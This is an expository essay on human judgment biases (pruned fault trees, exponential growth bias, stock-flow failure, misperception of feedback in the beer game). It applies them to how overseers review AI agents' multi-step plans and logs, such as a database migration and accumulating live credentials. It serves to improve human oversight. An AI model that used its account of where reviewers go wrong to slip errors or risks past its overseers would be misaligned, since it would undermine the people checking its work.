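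Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "other". One pruned version omitted the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, to which the first group had attributed another 39%. Students who saw this version should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "other". Slovic and colleagues report that these students attributed only twice the first group's share to "other", and assigned the remaining failures to the branches they were shown. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches.

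The shares had to add up to 100, so this result alone does not show that anyone thought the car more reliable. A second study tested that directly, and people who saw a pruned tree judged a starting failure from any cause to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did.

Reviewers of a written plan are prone to the same omission, perhaps more so, because a plan rarely has a line like "all other problems", which reminded the students that their diagram was incomplete. In the migration, the agent copies the customer records in steps 21 to 45 and switches the website over in steps 55 to 58. No step deals with customers who open an account in between, so they will be missing from the new database. A reviewer who checks whether each step is sensible can approve all sixty without noticing this problem.

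*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible explanations for Fischhoff and colleagues' result. Under the availability explanation, people overlook the missing causes because those causes do not come to mind. Under the ambiguity explanation, people think of the missing causes but count them under a branch that is still in the diagram, as when someone files an ignition fault under "other engine problems". Under the credibility explanation, people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. To tell these apart, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the diagram's cover story was and separately observed which causes people could think of themselves.

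Ambiguity would make the original finding much less worrying, because people's estimates would still include the missing causes under other names. But ambiguity cannot easily explain why a pruned tree lowered the estimate for all causes together. Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation either, since the mechanics knew that cars have ignition systems. If credibility is the main cause, a reviewer who trusts the plan's author more should be more likely to overlook what the plan omits. Trusting a competent author's list is reasonable, but an agent that writes fluent and orderly plans may look more thorough than it is.

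The layout of a list also affects people's estimates. Slovic and colleagues report that splitting one branch into two raised the share of failures that people attributed to the same problems by about 30%. They found that the amount of detail under a branch made little difference, because people could judge how troublesome a branch was from its name. *One Too Many?* reports three studies in which people used the number of risk factors as a cue to how likely a bad outcome was. Slovic and colleagues also warn that an engineer who lists the ways buried nuclear waste could escape, to explain that each is improbable, may frighten the audience.

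Long lists of hazards tend to make an undertaking look more dangerous. A plan, however, lists things that are supposed to go right, so experiments on hazard lists cannot tell us whether a longer plan looks more fragile or more careful to the reader.

### When the mistake changes a decision

A biased estimate does harm only if it changes the decision. Suppose the retailer can choose between two migration plans, and that no later step repairs an error.

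| Plan | Average chance that a step is right | Sum of the error rates | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 steps at 99% | 99% | 60% | 55% |
| 10 steps at 97% | 97% | 30% | 74% |

A reviewer who judges the plans by the quality of their steps prefers the long plan, which is by far the worse choice. A reviewer who adds up the risks overestimates the danger of both plans but still prefers the short one. A reviewer who has no view about error rates but distrusts long plans on principle also prefers the short one.

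Averaging also makes the verdict depend on how the agent formats its plan. If the agent groups the sixty steps into ten lines of six, each line succeeds 94% of the time, so the average drops from 99% to 94% even though the whole plan still succeeds 55% of the time.

These methods usually rank plans of equal length correctly. Sixty steps at 99% come out ahead of sixty steps at 98% with any of them, so a rater who compares two attempts of similar length may pick the better one while overrating both. The ranking can be wrong when most of a plan's risk is in one step. Ten steps that each have a 94% chance of success will all succeed 54% of the time. Nine certain steps and one with a 50% chance will all succeed only 50% of the time, but this plan looks better under both averaging and adding, because its average success rate is 95% and its error rates add up to 50% rather than 60%. The migration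 has a step of this kind if the duplicate rule is much harder to get right than the rest.

When there is only one plan to approve or refuse, and no others to rank it against, the decision depends on the estimate itself. If a failed migration would cost the retailer three times what a successful one would gain it, the head of IT should approve only a plan with more than a 75% chance of success. If she believes the sixty-step plan has a 90% chance when the true figure is 55%, she will approve a plan she should refuse. If failure would cost only a tenth of what success would gain, she should approve any plan with more than a 9% chance, so the same mistake would not change her decision. The bias is therefore most harmful when failure is expensive. It can also lead her to skip a check that would have been worth doing.

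### Steps that fail together

Multiplying the steps' chances of success can also be the wrong method. It gives the right answer if each number is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps were right. But an overseer is more likely to know how often an agent's steps succeed in general. When errors cluster in certain runs, multiplying that general rate makes the plan look less likely to succeed than it is.

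An agent might misunderstand the old database in one migration out of ten and get a tenth of the steps wrong in that migration, but make no errors in the other nine. Overall, 1% of its steps would be wrong, so multiplying the per-step success rates would again give 55%, but 90% of its migrations would succeed. A reviewer who started from 99% and lowered the estimate only to 90% would be right, while one who multiplied might reject a good plan.

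Knowing only how often each step fails does not determine the chance that every step succeeds. If each of sixty steps goes wrong in 1% of migrations, that chance can be as low as 40%, when no two errors ever fall in the same migration, or as high as 99%, when they always fall in the same ones. Adding the error rates gives the highest possible risk of failure, 60%, and averaging them gives the lowest, 1%. A reviewer who adds them will therefore never understate the risk, however the errors are related, but she may reject many plans that would have worked.

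Agents' errors cluster. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents had an error rate of 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. If those rates held throughout a long run, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. Multiplying with that overall rate gives a thirty-step run a 23% chance of containing no error, but the chance is actually 40%, because the error rate is only 3.0% until the first error occurs. Agents can also recover from errors, which makes the chance of a successful run higher still. An optimistic reviewer may therefore come close to the truth without having considered recovery.

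Clustering has the opposite effect when a plan relies on safeguards that back one another up. Engineers who assess nuclear reactors worry about what Slovic and colleagues describe as common-mode failures, in which safety systems that seem independent all fail from one unanticipated cause. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same errors. In the migration, the head of IT has only the agent's count of the records to go on, so she will miss every wrong merge that the count missed.

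## Exponential growth bias

When an agent's later steps build on damaged work, the damage can grow by a percentage of its current size. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage. People with this bias neglect compounding (growth on top of earlier growth) and judge roughly as if the quantity rose by the same amount each time.

Suppose ten customer records in the retailer's migration are corrupt, and the agent uses existing records to fill gaps in others, so the number of corrupt records grows by 20% per step. After 20 steps, about 383 records are corrupt. Someone who adds 20% of the original ten, or two records, at each step expects only 50.

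### A measure of the bias

Two economists, Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, describe the bias with a single number, α, for the accuracy of a person's perception. If a quantity grows at a rate i for n periods, a person with accuracy α believes that it will multiply by

(1 + αi)ⁿ + (1 − α)in.

At α = 1 the second term vanishes and the first is the correct answer, (1 + i)ⁿ. At α = 0 the formula becomes 1 + in, which is a straight line. A person in between reasons as if part of the interest went into an account that compounds and the rest lay under a mattress. For the ten corrupt records, the formula gives these expectations:

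| Accuracy (α) | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no compounding) | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.53 | 21 | 37 | 94 |
| 0.9 | 24 | 54 | 278 |
| 1 (correct) | 25 | 62 | 383 |

After one step every row would show 12, because nothing has compounded yet. After five steps the worst guess is only five records too low, so a reviewer who watches the start of a run gets little warning that her method is wrong. The error also depends heavily on the growth rate. At 5% per step, someone who ignores compounding altogether underestimates the total by only 25% after 20 steps.

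Levy and Tasoff asked 569 people from a representative panel of US households ten questions and paid them for accuracy. One question asked, in effect, what $100 would be worth after 20 periods of growth at 10%. The correct answer is $673, while linear growth would give $300. Respondents had a week and could use any tool. Levy and Tasoff scored each person's answers with a parameter α, which is 0 for someone who treats growth as linear and 1 for someone who compounds correctly. The median α was 0.53. A third of respondents had an α of zero, and only 4% were fully accurate.

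About three quarters of respondents correctly answered a question with only one period of growth, so difficulty with percentages in general does not explain these results. Levy and Tasoff found that α did not vary with age or education but did vary with wealth. After adjusting for income, age and education, they found that a fully accurate person had 55% to 90% more savings than a fully biased one, though they caution that the bias may not be the cause.

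### Pollution, savings and infections

The experiment that researchers usually cite for the bias was published by Wagenaar and Sagaria in 1975. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) describes how they showed people an air pollution index for 1970 to 1974, with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked some of them to predict the index for 1979. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so it would reach roughly 22,000. Ninety per cent of participants gave less than half the correct value, and two thirds gave less than a tenth.

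Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, judged this experiment seriously flawed and called it a reminder that experienced researchers also underestimate exponential dynamics. The task has at least one weakness. McKenzie and Liersch point out in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* that people who see only the first few values of a series cannot know whether the pattern will continue. A participant who expected the government to act on pollution would have given a sensible answer that counted as a mistake. Small misreadings also have large effects. Someone who took the growth factor from the first two values, 3 and 7, would predict about 10,000, less than half of 22,000.

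The 1975 percentages are therefore a poor guide to the size of the bias, but later experiments that stated the growth rate and left nothing to extrapolate also found it. McKenzie and Liersch asked 99 students how much money would be in a retirement account after 40 years of $400 monthly deposits at 10% annual interest. The answer is about $2.3 million. The median answer was $223,000 among students who guessed and $211,200 among those who worked it out with a basic calculator. Most of the calculator group added up the deposits and applied the 10% interest only once, to the total. Everyone in that group thought they would have done worse without the calculator, and 88% of the guessers thought they would have done better with one.

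In a second experiment, students estimated how much a late saver must put away each month to catch up. Alan saves $100 a month for 40 years at 10% interest, while Bill waits 20 years before he starts. Bill would have to save $773 a month to end up with as much as Alan, but the median answer was $200. Students who could explain compound interest did no better than those who could not. McKenzie and Liersch concluded that the bias makes catching up later seem easier than it is. A reviewer who is tempted to postpone a repair could make the same error.

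People do worse still when new amounts keep arriving while the old ones grow. In *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (McGowan, Lunn and Robertson, 2019), 77 members of the Irish public estimated the growth of savings at 5% a year. For a single deposit, the median estimate was 84% of the correct value after 20 years. For yearly deposits, it was 60% after 20 years and 34% after 40. Participants neglected the interest and also failed to add up the deposits. Damage from the duplicate rule in the migration could accumulate in the same way. If the existing damage also grew by 5% with each batch, the migration would end with about 190 damaged records instead of 100.

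In the same study, expertise improved the median estimate, but individual experts were still often far off. At a conference on economics and psychology, McGowan and colleagues gave 39 participants, almost all of them researchers, half a minute per question and no calculator. Their median estimates for 30 years were 4% and 8% too high, but the middle half of their estimates for the single deposit ranged from 58% to 393% of the correct value. They knew they had to correct for compounding but could do so only roughly. Averaging such experts' estimates would give a good estimate, but a company that asks just one of them to approve a plan could get an estimate that is far too low or too high.

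People also show the bias when they recall past growth. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked people in March 2020 to recall the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. On average, participants remembered nearly linear growth. They overestimated the first three days and underestimated the last two, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7%. An overseer reading a finished trajectory can check the real numbers instead of relying on memory, if the agent recorded them.

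### What students would pay for help

People who know they are bad at such estimates can ask for help. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016), 96 students at the Claremont Colleges in California answered, without a calculator, 32 questions about growing and shrinking assets. The computer picked one question at random to determine each student's pay. A perfect answer earned $25, one that was 10% off earned $24, and one that was 50% or more off earned nothing.

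In the first phase, the students gave an unpaid first answer to each question. They also stated the most they would pay for the correct answer and, separately, for the use of a spreadsheet. The computer would then draw a random price for some students, who would buy the help only if the price was below their limit. Since the limit did not affect the price, a student did best by stating what the help was worth to her. If she expected to earn $15 on her own, she should offer $10 for the correct answer. Students had to pass a test on this rule before they could start.

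In the second phase, the students answered all the questions again, this time for money. Levy and Tasoff randomly assigned 52 of them to work without help and 38 to get the spreadsheet for free. Another two received correct answers, and four could buy help at the random prices. The analysis covers 48 of the unaided students and 36 of those with the spreadsheet, because the formula for α did not converge for the other six.

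The unaided students would have earned $11.33 on an average question, and having the correct answer would have earned them $13.67 more. They offered $5.70 for it, as if they expected to earn more than $19 on their own. Across all their questions, 86% of the students were overconfident. A dislike of risk or arithmetic would have raised their offers, so neither explains why the offers were so low.

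The same students offered $4.52 for the spreadsheet, so stinginess is not a convincing explanation either. Yet students who had the spreadsheet earned only 14 cents more than those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On almost half of the questions, students offered as much for the spreadsheet as for the correct answer, as if they expected to make no mistakes with it.

The spreadsheet finding is the weaker of the two. The students had not seen the program when they made their offers and may have expected something more familiar. Those who received it had also done slightly worse in the first phase, which could hide a modest benefit.

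Levy and Tasoff also estimated what students should have offered if they had known their answers were scattered but not that they were systematically wrong. That amount was about $11, still nearly twice what they offered, so the students misjudged both their bias and their precision. Those with the lowest α were the most overconfident, though this follows partly from the measure, since a student who earns little has more room to overestimate herself.

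If reviewers resemble these students, asking them to get a second opinion when they feel unsure will not work well, because the head of IT who expects 50 corrupt records may feel quite sure. She may also be too willing to rely on a tool she has not learned to use.

### Doubling times and short lessons

The same growth looks different when it is described by its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested this in March 2020 on 227 participants, nearly all students at Swiss universities in subjects such as law, medicine and architecture. Participants estimated by intuition how many infections a country with 974 would have after 30 days. One group saw daily growth rates and the other saw doubling times. Participants also estimated how many infections the country would avoid by slowing the spread from the faster of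 two rates to the slower.

| Question | Correct answer | Median with growth rates | Median with doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth: 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Fast growth: 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Infections avoided by slowing the growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

When participants saw growth expressed as doubling times, the share who underestimated fast growth fell from 90% to 67%. Doubling times make the arithmetic simpler. A number that doubles every three days doubles ten times in 30 days, which multiplies it by 1,024. The corrupt records double about every four steps, so they double about five times in 20 steps, from ten to 320. This estimate is still too low, but it is much closer than 50.

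The question about slowing the growth most closely resembles a reviewer's decision about whether to add a check to a plan. Participants did worst on it, and more than half gave an answer that was too low even given their own answers to the first two questions. Suppose a plan starts with 10 corrupt records, and a check would reduce their growth from 20% to 5% per step. Over 20 steps, the check would prevent about 357 corrupt records, but a reviewer who assumes linear growth would expect it to prevent 30 and might decide that it isn't worth the delay.

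Knowing about the bias did little to prevent it. Most participants in both groups (83% and 91%) believed that the others had underestimated the fast growth, but their own answers were also mostly too low.

Short lessons have had mixed results. McKenzie and Liersch showed some students a graph of savings over 40 years, asked them a few questions that drew attention to how the curve steepens, and then took the graph away. Afterwards, 52% of these students recognised that Alan would end up with more than Bill if Bill saved $300 a month for 20 years, compared with 34% of students who had seen no graph. But the lesson didn't give them a good sense of the amounts. Their median estimate of what Bill would have to save each month to catch up was $325, not reliably different from the other group's $250 and far below the correct $773.

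Levy and Tasoff gave 185 people in their US sample an adjustable graph of how $100 grows at the relevant interest rates. The graph made some questions almost trivial, yet the people who had it did no better than the 384 who didn't. Levy and Tasoff suspect that anyone who would have used the graph was already using a tool of their own. The 6% of respondents who reported using an online calculator had a median α of 0.96, though they may have been better at such questions to begin with.

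More practical lessons seem to work somewhat better. McKenzie and Liersch report that Eisenstein and Hoch reduced people's errors by teaching them the "rule of 72", which gives the approximate doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. McGowan and colleagues had participants practise with a calculator that shows the cost of delaying a pension. This partly corrected their underestimates, mainly among people with more education and no pension.

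Better estimates can also change what people want to do. Lammers and colleagues found that correcting the misperception increased support for social distancing. McKenzie and Liersch showed employees of a large company either their current retirement savings or the projected value at retirement. Interest in saving more rose among 41% of those who saw the projection and 27% of those who saw the current balance. Employees who saw the projection did not have to understand exponential growth, because someone else had done the calculation.

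### Errors that grow during an agent's run

A reviewer has a harder task than the people in most of these experiments, because nobody tells her the growth rate and she first has to notice that the damage is growing exponentially. Schonger and Sele warn that people who think of exponential growth as always fast may fail to recognise it early on. If the ten records became corrupt at step 12, there would be 25 by step 17, compared with 20 under linear growth, and few people would see a pattern in that difference.

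By step 46, when the agent begins its own checks, there would be about 4,900 corrupt records, but a straight-line projection gives 78. A reviewer who expects 78 might reasonably leave the problem to those checks. If she had stepped in at step 15, she would have had to repair only 17 records.

Such growth cannot continue for long, because at 20% per step all 25,000 customer records would be corrupt after 43 steps. There is also no good evidence that agents' errors grow at a steady rate. Rahman and colleagues measured how often agents err, but not how quickly the damage spreads. The bias matters when damage spreads quickly and nobody interrupts it. At 2% per step, ten corrupt records would become 15 after 20 steps, and a straight-line estimate would give 14, so the bias would hardly matter.

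When an agent alternates between spreading damage and repairing it, the same bias can make a reviewer too pessimistic. Levy and Tasoff asked about an asset whose alternating gains and losses cancelled out exactly, although the percentages had a positive average. 58% of respondents thought the asset would gain value, and only 22% thought it would lose value. Suppose damage in a database grows by 50%, the agent then repairs half of it, and this cycle happens five times. A hundred damaged records fall to 24, but a reviewer who adds up the percentages, plus 50 and minus 50, expects there still to be a hundred.

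### Why chains of steps are different

It would be easy to conclude that exponential growth bias also explains why people overestimate the chance that every step of a long plan succeeds. Both problems involve raising a number to a power. But in a chain of independent risks the quantity shrinks, and for a shrinking quantity a straight line errs in the other direction. If each of n steps fails with probability e, then

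(1 − e)ⁿ ≥ 1 − ne.

If each of n steps has an independent chance p of failing, the chance that every step succeeds is (1 − p)^n. Someone who ignores compounding estimates it as 1 − np, which overstates the risk of failure. For 60 steps with a 1% risk each, they would expect 40% of runs to succeed, when the true figure is 55%. The linear estimate is too low because it subtracts 1% of all runs at every step, including runs that already contain an error. At 100 steps it reaches zero, although 37% of runs would still succeed.

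Levy and Tasoff's formula predicts that a person with the median α of 0.53 would put the chance that all 60 steps succeed at about 44%. Exponential growth bias thus predicts that people will be too optimistic about errors that multiply and too pessimistic about pⁿ, the chance that all n steps succeed.

Levy and Tasoff tested the prediction for shrinking quantities with three questions about assets that lose a constant percentage of their value. About twice as many respondents underestimated the final value as overestimated it. This result also counts against the simpler explanation that people underestimate change of any kind, because they would then have overestimated the final value.

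Errors people make about assets don't necessarily carry over to probabilities, however. Bar-Hillel's gamblers made the opposite mistake on a problem with the same arithmetic, since drawing seven times from the bag is like holding an asset that loses 10% of its value seven times. Someone with exponential growth bias would subtract 10 percentage points for each draw, put the chance of winning at 30%, and refuse the bet. Most people took it, so the bias does not explain their mistake.

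The two results may differ because people subtract when given a loss of 10% but stay near 90% when given a 90% chance of success. The whisky experiment by Juslin and colleagues fits this explanation, since students mostly added when they saw chances of error and leaned towards the average when they saw chances of success. If reviewers behave in the same way, they may approve the sixty-step migration too readily when told that every step is 99% reliable, and reject it too quickly when told that every step carries a 1% risk.

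## Accumulation, delay and feedback

Some harm in an agent's run accumulates without compounding, as when the duplicate rule damages customer records in every batch. To know how much damage remains, a reviewer has to add up the damaged records and subtract the repaired ones. Many well-educated people get this kind of problem wrong, although it should be much easier than multiplying sixty probabilities or following compound growth.

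### A bathtub and a department store

The damaged records form a stock, and the rates at which a stock fills and drains are its flows. The usual illustration is a bathtub, in which the water is the stock, the tap supplies the inflow and the drain takes the outflow. If Sₜ is the stock at the end of minute t, and Iₜ and Oₜ are the inflow and outflow during that minute, then

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + Iₜ − Oₜ.

The water in a bathtub rises whenever more flows in than out, even if the inflow is falling. If the drain takes 4 litres a minute and someone turns the tap down from 10 litres a minute to 8, the tub keeps filling. The level starts to fall only when the tap supplies less than 4.

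In 2000, Booth Sweeney and Sterman showed graduate students a picture of a bathtub with graphs of its inflow and outflow, and asked them to sketch the amount of water over time. *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) reports that fewer than half drew it correctly. But the students averaged 83% on the simplest version, according to *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?* (Sterman, 2009). Apparently they could follow very simple flows but struggled when the flows were more complicated.

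In the department store task, which requires no drawing, Cronin and colleagues gave 173 students at MIT's business school a graph of how many people entered and left a shop each minute for 30 minutes. The students had to say when the most people entered, when the most people left, and when the most and the fewest people were in the shop. All of them had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

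The answers require no calculation. More people enter than leave until minute 13, and more leave than enter afterwards, so the shop is fullest at minute 13, where the two lines cross. The area between the lines is twice as large after that point as before it, so the shop loses more people than it gained and is emptiest at the end. Twelve members of the school's support staff were asked which area was larger, and all of them answered correctly.

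Of the students, 96% found the minute when the most people entered the shop, and 95% found the minute when the most people left. But only 44% could say when the shop was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. Cronin and colleagues use the term "stock-flow failure" for this inability to infer a stock (here, the number of people in the shop) from its flows (people entering and leaving).

### The correlation heuristic

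The most common mistakes in the department store task were to pick the moments when the store was filling or emptying fastest. Of the students, 29% thought the store was fullest at minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the widest margin, and 30% thought it was emptiest at minute 17, when departures exceeded arrivals by the widest margin. Cronin and colleagues explain these answers by the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows.

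In a test of this explanation, 282 students each drew a curve of the number of people in the shop for one of eight patterns of arrivals and departures. Only 54% drew the right general shape. Of the wrong drawings, 71% had exactly the shape of the inflow or of the net flow (inflow minus outflow). The success rate ranged from 83% when both flows were constant to 19% when arrivals followed an S-shaped curve.

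The heuristic does work in one case. If the net flow grows exponentially, so does the stock, and the two curves look alike. Many familiar quantities have grown roughly like this for decades. Cronin and colleagues give the example of the US federal deficit and the national debt, which were closely correlated as both rose over half a century. Someone who had watched this might expect the debt to fall when the deficit falls, but the debt keeps rising until the government runs a surplus.

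Sterman and Booth Sweeney found in 2007 that most of the adults they tested made the same mistake about greenhouse gases. Human emissions were then about twice the amount that natural processes removed from the atmosphere. Most participants thought that concentrations would follow the pattern of emissions, and so believed that concentrations could level off while emissions still exceeded removal. The task is close to a reviewer's, because someone who reasons this way will approve a climate policy that cannot reach its goal.

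### Thirteen live credentials

Suppose an agent runs a company's cloud services. It creates access credentials (passwords or keys that let a program into a system) for its jobs and revokes old ones. It starts with none outstanding.

| Day | Created | Revoked | Net change | Outstanding at end of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | +6 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | +4 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | +2 | 12 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | +1 | 13 |

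The agent creates half as many credentials on day 4 as on day 1, but the number outstanding has more than doubled. That number will not fall until the agent creates fewer than four credentials a day. Even if the agent created none from day 5 onwards, it would need four more days to revoke all thirteen. A reviewer who relies on the correlation heuristic would wrongly consider day 1 the most dangerous and think the problem was going away.

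An attacker can use any credential that still works, so the risk depends on how many are live (a stock), but a log of actions shows only creations and revocations (flows). The log for day 4 consists of five creations and four revocations, all of which look harmless, and doesn't show that thirteen credentials are live. A reviewer who sees only the logs for days 3 and 4 can work out that the number rose by three, but she can't work out the total without knowing how many were live when day 3 began.

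The chance of a leak accumulates as well. Suppose each outstanding credential has a 0.1% chance of leaking each day. The last column adds up to 41 credential-days over the first four days, which gives a chance of about 4% that at least one credential leaks. If the agent then creates four credentials and revokes four on each of the next four days, thirteen stay outstanding throughout, which gives 52 credential-days and a chance of about 5%. The company is at greater risk in the second period, even though the agent is less active and its log looks more routine.

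A running total would solve the problem and is easy to calculate, but an experiment by Cronin and colleagues suggests that some reviewers would get it wrong even if they thought to calculate one. They told 37 undergraduates that a shop started empty and that ten people entered and five left every minute, then asked them to write down how many people were in it after each of the first five minutes. The correct answers are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Eighteen students got this wrong, and most of them wrote 5 every time, which is the change per minute, not the total.

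The students then answered the usual four questions about a graph covering five minutes. About half of those who had kept the running total correctly could say when the shop was fullest, but none of the others could. Even people who can keep a running total when told to may not realise that a new problem needs one.

### What does not explain the failure

People might have trouble with graphs, with the setting or with making an effort, rather than with accumulation itself. Cronin and colleagues tested each possibility in turn. They began by presenting a shorter version of the task, covering 12 minutes, in four formats:

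| Format | Found when the shop was fullest | Found when it was emptiest |
|---|---|---|
| Line graph | 52% | 41% |
| Bar graph | 69% | 55% |
| Table | 54% | 45% |
| Text | 47% | 42% |

The bar graph may have helped a little, but the difference could be due to chance. Tables and text did not help, although they gave the exact numbers. The result for text matters most for oversight, because an agent's log is also a list of events in words and numbers.

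Changing the setting didn't clearly help either. When the same graph described water in a bathtub, 23% of participants could say when the stock was largest, compared with 22% for the shop and 38% for the distance between two cars. But only 47 people took part, and 13 of them saw the bathtub, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

To test whether low effort explained the errors, Cronin and colleagues let 32 students leave as soon as they had answered all four questions correctly, and otherwise kept them for up to an hour. On the first attempt, 16% of them could say when the shop was fullest, about the same as the 19% in a group with no such incentive. The experimenter told students which answers were wrong, but not why, and had them try again. Many were incredulous. Of the 27 who had got the question about the fullest time wrong, only four answered it correctly on the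 second attempt.

Cronin and colleagues concluded that the mistakes were not just carelessness, which seems right. But their results also suggest that feedback works if people get enough of it. Nine of the remaining 23 students found the answer on the third attempt, and 81% of the group eventually found it, though some may have just guessed one minute after another. Reviewers rarely get such prompt feedback.

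Expertise in the subject also helps only to a limited extent. In *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure*, Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010) gave 180 medical students and 180 students from another university a graph in one of six versions, which differed only in their labels. One version showed the fluid that a patient received through a drip and lost as urine. A third of the medical students could say when the patient's body held the most fluid, compared with 3% of the others. Across all six versions, the figures were 29% and 13%.

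The medical students had no clear advantage on the other three medical problems, about bone, blood glucose and body temperature. The glucose problem may have been a poor test because it treated the hormones glucagon and insulin as the inflow and outflow of glucose. The hormones only regulate those flows, so medical knowledge could have led students away from the expected answer. The medical students also averaged only a year and a half of training. Even so, the results give little reason to think that a head of IT will keep count of live credentials just because she knows what a credential is.

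### Prompts, analogies and a course

Cronin and colleagues think that many people lack the concept of accumulation. Later studies complicate this view by showing that fairly small changes can raise scores. Baghaei Lakeh and Ghaffarzadegan (2015), in *Does analytical thinking improve understanding of accumulation?*, suspected that people answer too intuitively. In their online experiment, some of the 400 participants first did a task meant to make them think analytically, and this increased the share of correct answers to the department store task.

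The wording of a stock-flow problem also affects how well people do on it. *Metacognition in action as a possible explanation for stock-flow failure* (Aşık and Doğança Küçük, 2021) describes an experiment in which fewer people failed when Fischer and Gonzalez (2016) encouraged them to look at a system as a whole and reworded the questions to match. In their own study, Aşık and Doğança Küçük had 40 mathematics education students think aloud as they worked on two stock-flow problems. The students had difficulty at every stage from reading the problem to checking the answer, and tended to do worse at the later stages.

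People may also learn the principle by comparing examples. Gonzalez and Wong (2011), in *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy*, gave participants two practice problems with the same graph, one about a bank account and one about a water tank, and asked what they had in common. For some participants, the stock in the practice problems rose and then fell, as it does in the department store task. Of these participants, 66% could later say when the store was fullest and 72% when it was emptiest. When the stock in the practice problems behaved differently, the figures were 42% and 39%.

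A second experiment, in which the two practice problems could also differ from each other, did not reproduce this overall benefit. Problems with the right kind of stock helped only the 25 people who had drawn the stock wrongly during practice. Analogy may help those who understand least, but the evidence is limited.

If a warm-up puzzle or a new wording can raise scores, some of the people who fail must already understand accumulation well enough to answer. Others evidently don't, including the students who wrote 5 five times. A prompt might be enough for a reviewer who understands accumulation but doesn't think to use it, while a reviewer who doesn't understand it needs teaching or a tool that does the sum.

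Sterman measured the effect of teaching in a half-term MIT course on system dynamics, the study of how stocks, flows and feedback make systems change over time. Students had two 80-minute sessions, reading and an assignment specifically on stocks and flows. In the ninth session, they drew the number of people in the shop for one of the eight patterns. The error rate was 25%, compared with 46% for the previous year's students, who had done the same task on their first day. The share of all students whose drawings copied a flow fell from 33% to 13%.

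The two classes had similar backgrounds, so the course probably caused most of the improvement. But 41% of students still failed on the most difficult patterns, even though they took the test in a course that cued them to think about stocks. Sterman asks whether they would do as well without that cue, as a reviewer would have to. Earlier studies of training had mixed results. In one of three experiments by Pala and Vennix (2005), students did worse after the course.

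### The beer game

Participants in these tasks only observe a stock, while an agent or its overseer usually acts on one, and each action changes the situation for the next decision. This feedback becomes hard to follow when actions take time to have an effect. People often act as if their past actions had no delayed effects, an error known as misperception of feedback.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) studied how people handle accumulation, delay and feedback using the beer distribution game, a management teaching game developed at MIT. Four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, they fill the orders they receive and order more beer from the next player up the chain, except that the factory brews its own. Orders and deliveries both take time, so beer arrives three or four weeks after a player orders it, or later if the supplier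 has run out. Each week, players are charged 50 cents for every case in stock and a dollar for every case they owe a customer. They may not discuss their plans, and the team with the lowest total cost wins a small pot of money.

The customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight cases a week from then on, but only the retailer sees their orders.

Sterman analysed eleven games with 44 players, after discarding others because of bookkeeping errors. The system was too complex for him to calculate the lowest possible cost, so his benchmark was the lowest cost that a simple ordering rule could achieve with no more information than the players had. The average team's costs were ten times this benchmark, and therefore at least ten times the lowest possible cost.

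The players' costs came from large swings in orders and stocks. Customers' orders rose by four cases a week, but the factory's orders rose by an average of 28, to a peak of 32. Players typically ran out of beer, built up a backlog of about 35 cases, ordered heavily, and some weeks later had a surplus of about 40 cases.

Sterman traced the swings mainly to orders that players had placed but not yet received. He compares such a player to a restaurant guest who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, because she is still hungry. A simple rule described most players' orders well:

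order = D + a(T − S − bL).

Here D is the demand the player expects, T is her target, S is the beer she has (less any she owes), and L is the beer on its way to her. The number a is the share of the gap she tries to close each week, and b is the share of the beer on its way that she takes into account. The best setting for b was 1, but the average player's was 0.34. Only five of the 44 players had a b above two thirds.

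Suppose a player is 30 cases short, tries to make up two thirds of the gap each week, and receives nothing for three weeks. Apart from what she needs for continuing demand, she orders the following amounts:

| Share of placed orders taken into account (b) | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 34% | 20 | 15 | 12 | 47 |
| All | 20 | 7 | 2 | 29 |

One factory player came close to the first row, trying to make up 65% of the gap every week and ignoring all the beer in production. This player's orders reached 50 cases a week, and stock later reached 69 cases, when the distributor was ordering only about five a week. Another factory player faced even larger orders from the distributor but fully counted the beer in production, and this player's orders swung less than the distributor's.

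The length of the delay matters as much as the failure to count orders already placed. Someone who ignores those orders and each week orders a fraction a of her shortfall will order a × n times what she needs if the first delivery takes n weeks. If a is two thirds, she orders twice the right amount over a three-week delay and four times the right amount over a six-week delay. If deliveries arrived within the week, ignoring placed orders would do no harm.

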